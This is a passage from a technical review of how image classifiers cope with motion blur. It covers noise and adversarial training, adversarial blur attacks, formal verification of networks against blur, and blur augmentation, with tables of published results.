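| Fog | 90.4 | 71.5 | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 |

The results for noise, fog and low contrast are as predicted. Motion blur is an exception, as noise training lowered accuracy on it by 9.6 points in one experiment and 3.6 in the other. Ford and colleagues found that noise training helped on only one of the five blurs, glass blur. That may be because glass blur also swaps nearby pixels at random, leaving a grain much like noise.

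The size of the loss on motion blur is uncertain. The two standard networks scored almost the same, but the noise-trained ones differed by 5.6 points. With 10,000 test pictures, the choice of pictures can't easily explain a gap that large, so the gap probably comes from differences in training. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network was also 2.6 points less accurate on clean pictures, which could explain most of its 3.6-point loss.

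The last column is a bigger problem for the frequency account. The low-pass filter forces a network to use low frequencies, and it raised accuracy on motion blur from 80.8% to 86.1%, even though accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.3% to 92.4%. It helped only modestly with shot noise, where noise training helped far more. If noise training worked only by moving a network towards low frequencies, it should have raised accuracy on motion blur too. It must therefore teach the network something other than, or in addition to, a preference for low frequencies.

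### Larger pictures and the JPEG problem

On full-size pictures, the result depends on how researchers add noise during training. Ford and colleagues trained the convolutional network InceptionV3 from scratch, adding noise of random strength, up to a standard deviation of 0.4, to every training picture. This left accuracy on ImageNet-C's motion blur at 35.3%.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) instead fine-tuned a trained network, adding noise of one fixed strength to half the pictures in each batch. With the same type of network, accuracy on motion blur rose from 36.1% to 42.8% at a noise strength of 0.4, and to 44.0% at 0.5.

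The table compares the recipes and shows how the file format affects the results. "In memory" means the program corrupts each picture and passes it straight to the network. The other columns use ImageNet-C's published files, which are JPEGs. Each cell gives accuracy before and after noise training.

| Corruption | Ford and colleagues, in memory | Ford and colleagues, JPEG | Rusak and colleagues, JPEG |
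|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 → 67.5 | 36.6 → 40.3 | 42.0 → 60.8 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 → 39.4 | 19.3 → 29.8 | 27.1 → 37.0 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 → 43.4 | 31.1 → 32.9 | 33.5 → 43.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 → 33.0 | 30.1 → 33.1 | 28.8 → 38.4 |
| Motion blur | not tested | 35.3 → 35.3 | 36.1 → 42.8 |

JPEG saves space by cutting a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounding the strength of each frequency within a block, usually most coarsely for fine detail. This rounding changes the pattern of noise that was independent from pixel to pixel. People can hardly see the difference, but it can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues was 57% accurate when the images were kept in memory and 10% accurate when they were saved as JPEG files.

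How images are stored therefore matters most when comparing noise with blur. Noise training improved accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27.2 points when the images were tested in memory, but appears to add only 3.7 when they were tested as JPEG files. The gains on the three blurs tested both ways changed by less than three points. JPEG still lowers the blur scores themselves, by more than nine points for the standard network on defocus. Software problems kept Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues from testing ImageNet-C's motion blur in memory, so their studies can't separate the effect of motion blur on large pictures from that of compression. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files are uncompressed.

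Training ResNet-50 with Rusak and colleagues' recipe gave a similar result. At a noise strength of 0.5, accuracy rose from 29% to 58% on Gaussian noise and from 39% to 43% on motion blur, while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. AugMix, which adds no noise, reached 54% on motion blur. Rusak and colleagues list motion and zoom blur among the corruptions on which their method does worse than the best method.

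They also chose the best noise strength by comparing accuracy on ImageNet-C itself, so their reported gains may be slightly too high. Their results still show that noise training doesn't have to harm accuracy on motion blur, though it helps far less with blur than with noise.

### Why noise training might fail on motion blur

The following explanations for the loss on CIFAR-10-C are hypotheses, which none of these experiments tested directly.

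The same blur removes more useful detail from a small picture than from a large one. An eight-pixel streak covers a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel picture and erases stripes that repeat four times across it. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the same streak erases stripes that repeat 28 times, but much broader shapes survive. If training on noise makes a network rely on middle frequencies instead of high ones, a long blur would remove the frequencies it relies on.

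The low-pass result counts against the simplest version of this idea. The filter kept stripes that repeat up to seven times across the picture, including those that an eight-pixel blur erases, yet the network that used this filter did better on motion blur than the standard network.

Another possibility is that noise training teaches a network to ignore faint contrast. In the twelve-pixel row, noise produces false upward steps as large as 19 between neighbouring pixels, while blur turns the real edge into four steps of 20. A network that has learned to ignore small steps as noise could ignore the blurred edge too. This would also explain the large accuracy losses under fog and low contrast, which weaken every edge in the picture.

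But Gaussian blur also weakens edges, and Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network improved by 6.4 points on Gaussian-blurred pictures. Researchers could test whether faint edges are the problem by increasing the contrast of motion-blurred pictures. If so, this should help a noise-trained network more than a standard one.

The training recipe may matter as much as either explanation. The clean half of each batch in Rusak and colleagues' method could keep a network from discarding faint but real detail. Their method also differs from Ford and colleagues' in noise strength and in starting from a trained network, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the cause. Rusak and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch, which worked less well than fine-tuning.

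### Later tests of the frequency account

Later work supports parts of the account, but not a simple rule that a low-frequency network handles both noise and blur. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned a network on pictures with altered contrast, a low-frequency change. The network improved on fog, frost and brightness, as the account would suggest, and on some kinds of noise. But it got worse on blur, which the account groups with noise.

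Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added single-frequency stripes to AugMix's training images, and the average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, there were large gains on several kinds of noise and substantial losses only on low contrast and impulse noise. They leave open whether tolerance of stripes at certain frequencies reliably predicts tolerance of corruptions made up of those frequencies.

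The most useful recent figures for motion blur come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, who class it as a mid-frequency corruption. They trained small vision transformers without labels on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without noise in a random square of each picture. These are the accuracies of a simple classifier on the resulting features:

| Test pictures | Without noise | With noise in a square |
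|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 21.7% | 48.7% |
| Motion blur | 37.4% | 38.2% |
| Defocus blur | 33.8% | 32.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| Fog | 38.4% | 40.2% |
| Low contrast | 45.8% | 47.8% |

Accuracy on noise more than doubled, while accuracy on motion blur rose by only 0.8 points, a gain small enough to be chance with 5,000 test pictures. Accuracy on fog and low contrast improved slightly, although the frequency account would predict a loss. However, the training noise covered only part of each picture, so it may have changed the network less than noise across the whole picture would have.

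Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on half-size pictures for the first three-quarters of training. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on motion blur but fell by 1.8 on defocus blur, 2.4 on Gaussian blur and 2.5 on Gaussian noise. The same change in training can therefore improve accuracy on motion blur while reducing it on other blurs as well as on noise, so results for Gaussian blur are an unreliable guide to results for motion blur.

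Two other studies found methods that help with lost detail but not with noise. In *Frequency Regularization*, Lu (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. High-frequency energy in the first layer's filters grew 3.2 times as much without the penalty as with it. The network trained with weight decay did over six points better on low-resolution pictures but worse under Gaussian noise. Weight decay shrinks all weights, so the smaller growth in high-frequency energy does not by itself prove a shift towards low frequencies.

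*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trained a network to respond similarly to a picture and a low-pass-filtered copy. Accuracy on noisy images fell by 1.9 points, while average accuracy over all corruptions rose by 0.3.

The evidence on low-frequency corruptions is more favourable. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), mild fog cut accuracy by as much as 70% on tasks that depend on texture. Removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%, which suggests that the networks had relied on low-frequency cues that fog alters. More generally, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites a large 2024 evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper as evidence against several explanations of robustness based on a network's biases.

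## How motion blur differs from adversarial perturbations

Ordinary motion blur doesn't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation for a particular picture and usually a particular model. A change too faint to see can therefore do more harm than a heavy blur. Rusak and colleagues let an attack change each pixel value by at most 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture would round most of it away. The attack still cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 18.1%, while the same type of network correctly labelled 38.7% of ImageNet-C's motion-blurred pictures.

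### How tiny changes add up

A common attack starts from the network's loss $J$, a number that rises as the network gives the true label less probability. With the same calculus that programs use in training, the attacker works out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attack then changes every pixel by the full permitted amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

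$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Stronger attacks take many small steps and bring the picture back within the limit after each one.

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, where every weight is +1 or −1, and each pixel value changes by $\varepsilon$. An adversarial attack chooses the sign of each change to harm the score, so the changes add up to $n\varepsilon$. Random noise has random signs, so most changes cancel and the score typically moves by only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the attack moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size.

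Ford and colleagues give an exact relationship for such linear classifiers. Take a picture, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ many times, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a 32 × 32 colour picture is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Neural networks aren't linear, but those that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this relationship. They conclude that adversarial examples are no surprise, given how often networks fail on noise.

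The argument applies only to noise that spreads equally in all directions of pixel space, which blur does not. A given kernel moves an image in one direction in that space, and the direction depends on the edges in the scene. A straight, steady blur has only two parameters, length and angle, so an attacker could try every combination. Thirty lengths and 180 angles make 5,400 kernels. The same exhaustive search would be impossible over 150,528 separate pixel values.

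### Why the usual guarantees do not cover blur

Many studies of adversarial robustness limit the change to any pixel value to 8/255, or about 0.031. Consider a row of pixels that crosses an edge from black (0) to white (1). An eight-pixel blur centred on the original position changes the seven pixels around the edge by

$$+0.125,\ +0.25,\ +0.375,\ -0.5,\ -0.375,\ -0.25,\ -0.125$$

The largest change is about 16 times the limit of 8/255, and even the smallest is four times the limit, so a proof that no change within the limit can alter the label doesn't apply to the blurred picture.

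Blur can also be larger in total than an adversarial perturbation. If the edge runs from top to bottom of a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur changes only 3% of the pixels, but its overall size, measured by the distance defined above, is about 1.8 times that of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 8/255. Blurring a faint edge, with a contrast below 16/255, stays within the 8/255 limit because blur changes the pixels beside an edge by at most half the edge's contrast.

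Raising the limit on each pixel's change to 0.5 would cover the blurred edge, but no useful classifier could meet it. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A guarantee for blur therefore has to be defined in terms of the blur itself rather than the change in each pixel.

### Effects on a network's features

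In the earlier example, an eight-pixel blur lowered the output of a 4 × 4 stripe filter from 640 to 0. A perturbation that changes each pixel by up to eight brightness levels can lower it by at most 16 × 8 = 128, even if the attacker targets this one filter.

The attacker doesn't need a large effect in the first layer, because the attacker chooses pixel changes whose effects combine and grow in later layers. In 2018, Fangzhou Liao and colleagues called this growth error amplification. Even the small perturbation left after they denoised an image could become large near the network's output.

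The effect of blur can also grow through the layers, as the effect of an attack does. Blurring the cat photograph described earlier changed the last layer's responses far more than the first layer's. The two studies used different networks and measures, so we can't tell from them which kind of change grows faster. It is safer to distinguish the two by their effect on the first layer, where strong blur can wipe out a response directly and a small perturbation can't.

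People can usually still recognise the object after an adversarial perturbation of 8/255, so nearly all the evidence for the label survives and a better classifier could use it. Motion blur, by contrast, can remove that evidence altogether.

### Whether adversarial training helps with motion blur

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training of the network. For each batch of pictures, a program finds harmful perturbations within the limit and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the resulting loss:

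$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The formula has no term for blur, so any benefit for blurred images is a side effect.

Ford and colleagues measured that side effect on CIFAR-10-C, and Rusak and colleagues measured it on ImageNet-C. Each cell shows percentage top-1 accuracy, averaged over five severities, for a standard network and then for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 has an added denoising layer.

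| Test pictures | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 81.2 → 80.5 | 38.7 → 30.4 | 48.4 → 30.9 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 → 83.5 | 38.7 → 21.4 | 45.1 → 22.1 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 → 82.8 | 36.2 → 31.4 | 40.5 → 32.0 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 → 80.2 | 26.8 → 30.8 | 32.8 → 31.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 → 82.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Fog | 90.4 → 72.7 | 45.8 → 5.8 | 49.1 → 4.6 |
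| Low contrast | 92.2 → 77.0 | 39.1 → 7.8 | 42.8 → 9.3 |

Compared with the standard network, adversarial training hardly changed accuracy on motion blur in the small images, but it raised accuracy on Gaussian blur by 6.8 points. Ford and colleagues write that it was better on all the blurs, meaning better than noise training. On ImageNet-C, it lowered accuracy on motion blur by 8.3 points in one network and 17.5 in the other.

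Much of the disagreement arises because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the standard network classifies 95% of clean images correctly. The adversarially trained network gets about 87% right under the mildest fog and contrast changes, which barely affect the standard network, so its clean accuracy is probably close to 87%. Motion blur lowers the standard network's accuracy by about 14 points and the adversarially trained network's by only six or seven. Adversarial training made the network less sensitive to blur, but the drop in clean accuracy cancelled the gain.

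On ImageNet, adversarial training caused a larger drop in clean accuracy and didn't reduce the fraction of that accuracy lost to motion blur. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifies 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the standard one. Under motion blur, they keep 50% and 51% of their clean accuracy, respectively. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also did worse than the standard one on the real blurry photographs described earlier.

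JPEG compression, which distorted some of the noise results, is an unlikely cause here. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 56.3% on ImageNet-C's JPEG compression test, compared with 53.4% for the standard one.

ImageNet has many similar classes, which may explain why the accuracy loss is so much larger there. With a limit of 8/255, an attacker can erase an edge of up to 16 brightness levels by darkening the brighter side and brightening the darker one. A network that withstands this can't rely on such faint edges. It may not need them to tell a ship from a frog, but it may need them to distinguish the more than 100 dog breeds in ImageNet. As with noise training, a loss of faint edges would explain the collapse under fog and low contrast but not the gain on Gaussian blur.

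The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks also differ in architecture and training recipe, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. On current evidence, adversarial training is a poor choice when motion blur is the main problem.

### Blur chosen by an attacker

An attacker can also search for the most harmful blur instead of adding a pattern to the pixels. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the added pattern with a weighted average. The value of the attacked picture at pixel $p$ is

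$$X^{\text{adv}}_p = \sum_{q} k_{pq}\,X_q, \qquad \sum_q k_{pq} = 1$$

where the $X_q$ are pixel values from the original picture and the $k_{pq}$ are weights that the attack adjusts. When every pixel had its own weights, the attack fooled Inception-v3 on 89.2% of pictures. But the results looked more like noise than blur, since no camera movement gives neighbouring pixels unrelated kernels.

A more natural version separates the main object from its background with a program that finds the most conspicuous region. The object and the background each slide in a straight line, and the attack blends 15 copies of the picture taken along the way. All pixels in a region share the same blending weights. The search starts from the sharp picture, calculates how the loss responds to the two movements and the weights, and adjusts them. It stops after ten rounds or as soon as the network is wrong.

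This version fooled Inception-v3 on about 65% of pictures. When Guo and colleagues fixed all the weights at 1/15, as in a steady movement, the rate fell to 36.4%. They call this normal blur, but its direction and length were still chosen adversarially. The 29-point gap therefore measures the benefit of choosing the weights, which is only part of the difference between deliberate and accidental blur.

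The permitted movement could also be as much as 40% of the picture's width, or about 120 pixels in the 299-pixel-wide pictures that Inception-v3 takes. At that limit, the 15 copies lie eight pixels apart and form separate ghost images instead of a streak. The starting position always keeps the largest weight, so one sharp copy remains the strongest. Guo and colleagues judged naturalness with an automatic image-quality score and by showing examples, neither of which tests whether a camera could have produced the picture.

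Defences against added noise gave little protection from adversarial blur. Blur computed for Inception-v3 fooled two adversarially trained versions of that network on 46.6% and 48.7% of pictures, compared with 20.5% and 17.4% for a widely used noise attack. It also fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on 65.6% of pictures, as often as it fooled the undefended Inception-v3. Guo and colleagues report that real camera movement can also produce blur that fools the attacked network, although in simulation such blur rarely fooled other networks.

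### Whether the attack resists deblurring

A deblurring network placed in front of the classifier might undo the attack. Guo and colleagues tested this with DeblurGAN-v2, first in its original form and then retrained on pictures from their attack. The table gives the share of pictures on which each blur succeeded. In both cases, the attack had computed the blur for Inception-v3.

| Classifier | Blur | No deblurring | Original deblurrer | Retrained deblurrer |
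|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Optimised weights | 65.3% | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| Inception-v3 | Equal weights | 36.4% | 15.2% | 26.4% |
| Inception-v4 | Optimised weights | 31.1% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Inception-v4 | Equal weights | 20.8% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Optimised weights | 30.0% | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Equal weights | 18.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |

Guo and colleagues measure resistance to deblurring by the relative drop in success rate, $r = (s - s')/s$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the rates before and after deblurring. A smaller drop means more resistance. With the original deblurrer on Inception-v3, the drop is 52% for optimised weights and 58% for equal weights. The gap is much larger on the other two classifiers. On Inception-v4, for example, the drop is 22% for optimised weights and 52% for equal weights.

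After retraining, deblurring instead removes a larger share of the optimised blur's successes than of the plain blur's on all three classifiers. On Inception-v3, the success rate drops by 65% for optimised weights and 27% for equal weights, leaving the optimised blur less successful than the plain one. On the other two classifiers, the optimised blur still succeeds more often.

The attack therefore seems to resist deblurring largely because its blur differs from the ordinary motion blur on which the deblurrer was trained. An attack on a system with a fixed, standard deblurrer could still benefit from that mismatch. However, equal-weight blur succeeded more often against the retrained deblurrer than against the original on every classifier. Retraining on both kinds of blur might avoid this, and an attacker who knew the deblurrer could include it in the search, but the experiments tested neither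 possibility.

### Proving that a blur cannot change the label

Testing thousands of blur kernels can reveal an error but can't rule one out. A formal verifier searches for a proof that a network gives the right label for every picture in a defined set. Many verifiers start with the range of values each pixel can take and calculate from it the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. If the final ranges guarantee that the correct label scores highest, the proof is complete. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an error exists. The verifier can then split the set into smaller parts and try again.

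Early attempts to verify networks against blur had limited success. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) reports that the 2021 method DeepCert could represent haze, contrast and blur, but its developers verified only haze and relied on ordinary tests for blur. A 2022 method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed let each pixel vary between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. This range includes the results of every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1, but also many pictures that no blur could produce. Even with 3 × 3 kernels, the method verified at most 30% of pictures for small classifiers, and sometimes none.

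Brückner and Lomuscio describe the blur with a single number, $z$, that runs from 0 for the sharp picture to 1 for the full blur. For a horizontal blur of three pixels, the kernel is

$$K(z) = \left(\frac{z}{3},\ 1 - \frac{2z}{3},\ \frac{z}{3}\right)$$

Every weight has the form $az + b$. The whole kernel is therefore $zA + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed grids of numbers. Since convolution is linear,

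$$I * K(z) = z\,(I * A) + I * B$$

for a picture $I$. A program can calculate both convolutions in advance and put them into an extra layer at the front of the network. The verifier then has one input, $z$, instead of thousands of pixels.

A row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 shows the benefit of tracking $z$. After the blur, the two middle pixels are $z/3$ and $1 - z/3$, which sum to 1 for every $z$. The 2022 method lets each pixel take any value from 0 to 1 independently, so their sum could be anything from 0 to 2. A neuron that adds these two pixels gives the same output for every $z$, but only the verifier that tracks $z$ can prove it.

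Brückner and Lomuscio used this method to verify most of their test cases for small kernels and weak blur, and some for large kernels and strong blur. The 2022 method verified none on the same networks.

A certificate of this kind covers only one picture and one direction of motion. The variable $z$ sets the mix of sharp and blurred pictures, not the length of the streak. Setting $z = 0.5$ with a nine-pixel kernel mixes half of the sharp picture with half of a nine-pixel streak, as if the camera had stood still for half the exposure. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a steady five-pixel streak. The mathematics allows several variables, so a verifier could include kernels of three, five, seven and nine pixels and all their mixtures, but the proof would be harder.

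Real blurred photographs also contain noise. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* introduces VeriDou, a framework that checks a network's robustness to convolutional distortions, such as blur, combined with independent changes to each pixel. In 14,340 test cases, it found many more failures in networks that had seemed highly robust when verifiers checked each type of change separately.

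### Why a certificate for camera position is not enough

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies networks against changes in camera position and angle, with an airport runway classifier as a case study. The proof covers every sharp image the camera could take within a range of positions. It does not extend to motion blur, because a blurred image is an average of such images, and a network can misclassify the average even if it classifies each sharp image correctly.

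A certificate that a classifier is robust to sideways shifts does not guarantee that it is robust to motion blur, which averages the shifted images. For example, a classifier can recognise stripes that repeat every eight pixels wherever the camera points, so the certificate could hold for any sideways shift. But an eight-pixel blur averages the stripes into plain grey. Robustness to shifts would imply robustness to blur for a linear classifier, because its score for an average image is the average of its scores for the individual images. Deep networks do not generally have this property.

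The certified movements can also be tiny. MetaRoom, one set of tasks in the verification competition described below, includes rotations of 0.00025 degrees. For the example camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that shifts the picture by about 0.004 pixels.

### Formal verification in 2026

Researchers have applied blur verification to at least one industrial system, a wildfire detector. *veriFIRE* (2026) uses the manufacturer's formula for how the detector's optics, rather than movement, blur a small, distant fire. The formula has four variables: two for the fire's offset, one for its intensity and one for the amount of blur, which varies with manufacturing. Verifiers couldn't handle the formula directly, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The proof therefore applies to the approximation, not the formula itself,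 but the approximation's error is negligible beside the sensor's noise.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the tasks that current general-purpose verifiers face. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines range calculations with repeated splitting. Second place went to vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. These are some of the image classifiers in the competition:

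| Task | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| MetaRoom, convolutional networks | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 |

VGG-16 is as large as the network in the 2016 blur study, but some of its 18 tasks allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have just two or three layers and classify about 60% of clean images correctly.

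Networks trained to make proofs against ordinary pixel changes easier still lose accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 network with 83.5% clean accuracy, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the test pictures keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255. With a limit of 8/255, a network of the same design had 57.2% clean accuracy, and the proven share was 35.5%.

Blur described by a few adjustable numbers may suit larger networks better, because splitting the range of one variable takes far fewer steps than splitting the ranges of thousands. The competition already includes image-generation networks with only five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. But each split requires calculations through the whole network, and the ranges tend to widen with every layer.

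## Training networks to tolerate blur

Blur augmentation adds artificially blurred copies of pictures to the training data. This prepares a network for typical blur, whereas adversarial training prepares it for the most harmful change within a limit. In the 2016 study, three passes through the augmented data recovered about nine-tenths of the accuracy that VGG-16 had lost to camera shake.

### Blur augmentation step by step

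For each batch of training pictures, a program does the following:

1. It decides at random which pictures to blur and which to leave sharp.
2. For each picture it will blur, it draws a kernel from a collection, such as a set of random camera-shake paths.
3. It convolves the picture with the kernel and keeps the label, since a blurred toucan is still a toucan.
4. It resizes the picture and cuts out a window of the size the network takes in.
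5. It calculates the loss on the whole batch and adjusts the weights, as in ordinary training.

If $q$ is the share of pictures that the program blurs, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-q)\,J_\theta(x,y) + q\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\,J_\theta(k*x,\,y)\Big]$$

where $k$ is a random kernel and $J_\theta$ is the loss, as before. The formula for adversarial training has a maximum where this one has an average over kernels. The program doesn't have to search for a harmful change, so each step costs little more than ordinary training.

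Networks usually train on objects of varying size, but enlarging a picture after blurring it also lengthens the streaks. Vasiljevic and colleagues therefore resized each picture before blurring it, making the shorter side 356, 384 or 410 pixels. They then shrank every picture by the same factor, so a given blur kernel always produced streaks of the same length in the network's input.

They started from the trained VGG-16 and made three passes through ImageNet's training pictures, the first two at a learning rate of 0.001 and the third at 0.0001. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. With 128 pictures in a batch, the three passes come to about 30,000 updates.

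### How much accuracy it recovers

For camera shake, the training set contained 20% sharp pictures, and the rest were blurred with 10,000 random paths. The test used other paths from the same generator, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising particular kernels. For defocus, the training set contained equal shares of sharp pictures and pictures blurred with disks of radius 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table gives top-5 accuracy at scale 256.

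| Test pictures | No fine-tuning | Sharp and camera shake | Sharp and four defocus sizes | Sharp and defocus of radius 4 | Only defocus of radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88% | 90.56% | 90.59% | 91.36% | 16.10% |
| Camera shake | 69.02% | 88.84% | 80.78% | 73.18% | 60.52% |
| Horizontal blur, 8 pixels | 83.32% | 88.52% | 80.66% | 81.09% | 28.02% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.48% | 87.79% | 89.44% | 89.84% | 67.03% |
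| Defocus, radius 8 | 60.97% | 82.36% | 87.01% | 66.90% | 88.43% |

Training VGG-16 on pictures blurred by camera shake raised its accuracy on such pictures by almost 20 points and lowered its accuracy on sharp ones by only 0.3 points. As with defocus, the blurred pictures must still have contained most of the evidence the network needed, and its architecture could use that evidence, since training had changed only the weights.

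The last column shows why training must include sharp pictures. A network trained only on strongly defocused pictures classified 88.43% of such pictures correctly, barely more than the 87.88% for a network trained on both sharp and strongly defocused pictures. But the first network's accuracy on sharp pictures, which were absent from its training data, fell to 16.10%.

Adding moderate defocus to the training pictures even raised accuracy on sharp ones, from 90.88% to 91.36%. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that mild blur adds useful variety, but three more passes through sharp pictures alone might have had the same effect.

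Fine-tuning didn't remove the disadvantage of large inputs. VGG-16 tuned at scale 512 on the four defocus sizes reached 81.54% accuracy under the strongest defocus, compared with 87.01% at scale 256. It also lost almost three points on sharp pictures.

Blur training can reduce accuracy on sharp pictures by more than it did here. The ResNet-50 trained on simulated motion blur, described in the comparison of synthetic and natural shifts, was more than eight points less accurate on ordinary pictures than a standard one. The share of sharp pictures in the training data, the strength of the blur and the starting weights could all affect the size of this loss, so anyone who uses blur augmentation should measure accuracy on sharp pictures as well.

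### Whether training on one blur helps with another

Training on camera shake improved accuracy on every blur in the table, which matters for a camera app because the type of blur in the next photograph is unpredictable. Accuracy on the eight-pixel horizontal blur rose from 83.32% to 88.52%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss relative to sharp images. The training recovered a similar share of the loss under strong defocus.

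Training on defocus blur helped with camera shake but not with straight motion. All the networks tuned on defocus did worse on horizontal blur than the original VGG-16, and the one tuned on four sizes of defocus blur fell 2.7 points to 80.66%. With 50,000 test images, that drop is far too large to be sampling error.

Vasiljevic and colleagues explain this by the direction of the blur. A defocus disk weakens fine detail equally at every angle, so each picture in a training set of sharp and defocused images has fine detail either at every angle or at none. A horizontal streak softens vertical edges but leaves horizontal edges crisp, a combination missing from that training set. Camera-shake paths run in many directions, and some are nearly straight, so training on them includes pictures of this kind.

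The same account can explain why defocus training helped with camera shake. Most shake follows a two-dimensional path and weakens detail at many angles, roughly as defocus does. Training a network on horizontal motion blur and testing it on vertical motion blur would check this explanation more directly, because the two differ only in direction.

The study's abstract reports "a fair amount of generalization" between blurs and concludes that one network can cope when the type of blur is unknown. However, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), who introduced the AugMix method in *AUGMIX*, cite the same study as evidence that blur training can fail on unseen blurs, or on the same blur at other settings. They also write that training on corruptions only encourages networks to memorise the ones they have seen.

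Networks trained on defocus blur failed on straight motion blur. However, the network trained on camera shake gained 21 points on strong defocus, so it had not merely memorised camera shake.

Lébl, Šroubek and Flusser (2023), in *Impact of Image Blur on Classification and Augmentation of Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested transfer more systematically. They retrained a ResNet-18 on one type of blur at a time and tested it on four: uniform, random, Gaussian and motion. One task was to recognise 38 faces, with a single photograph of each and kernels up to 125 pixels wide in pictures 256 pixels wide. The other was to tell cats, dogs, cattle, goats and deer apart in ImageNet pictures, with kernels up to 19 pixels wide. These are the accuracies on Gaussian and motion blur:

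| Blur in training | Faces, Gaussian blur | Faces, motion blur | Animals, Gaussian blur | Animals, motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 46.6% | 38.6% | 67% | 58% |
| Random | 29.2% | 45.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gaussian | 99.9% | 55.7% | 70% | 70% |
| Motion | 82.0% | 99.9% | 68% | 74% |

They conclude that transfer between blur types is weak. On the faces, training on motion blur prepared the network fairly well for Gaussian blur, but training on Gaussian blur helped much less with motion blur. The 2016 study can't confirm this asymmetry, because none of its networks trained on straight motion blur, and training on camera shake helped with defocus and vice versa.

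The asymmetry nearly disappears on the animal task. A network trained on Gaussian blur scored 70% on motion blur, four points below one trained on motion blur itself. The face task is also an odd test of recognition, because the network only has to match a heavily blurred copy to one of 38 photographs it has already seen. The animal results are a better guide to ordinary classifiers, although they cover only five classes.

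The studies also measure transfer against different standards. Vasiljevic and colleagues compare training on one blur with training on no blur, while Lébl and colleagues compare it with training on the blur being tested. Camera-shake training would count as a success on strong defocus by the first standard, with a gain of 21 points, but it would still fall five to six points short of networks trained on strong defocus. Both groups nevertheless recommend training on a variety of blurs unless the type is known.

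### Whether training on short blur helps with long blur

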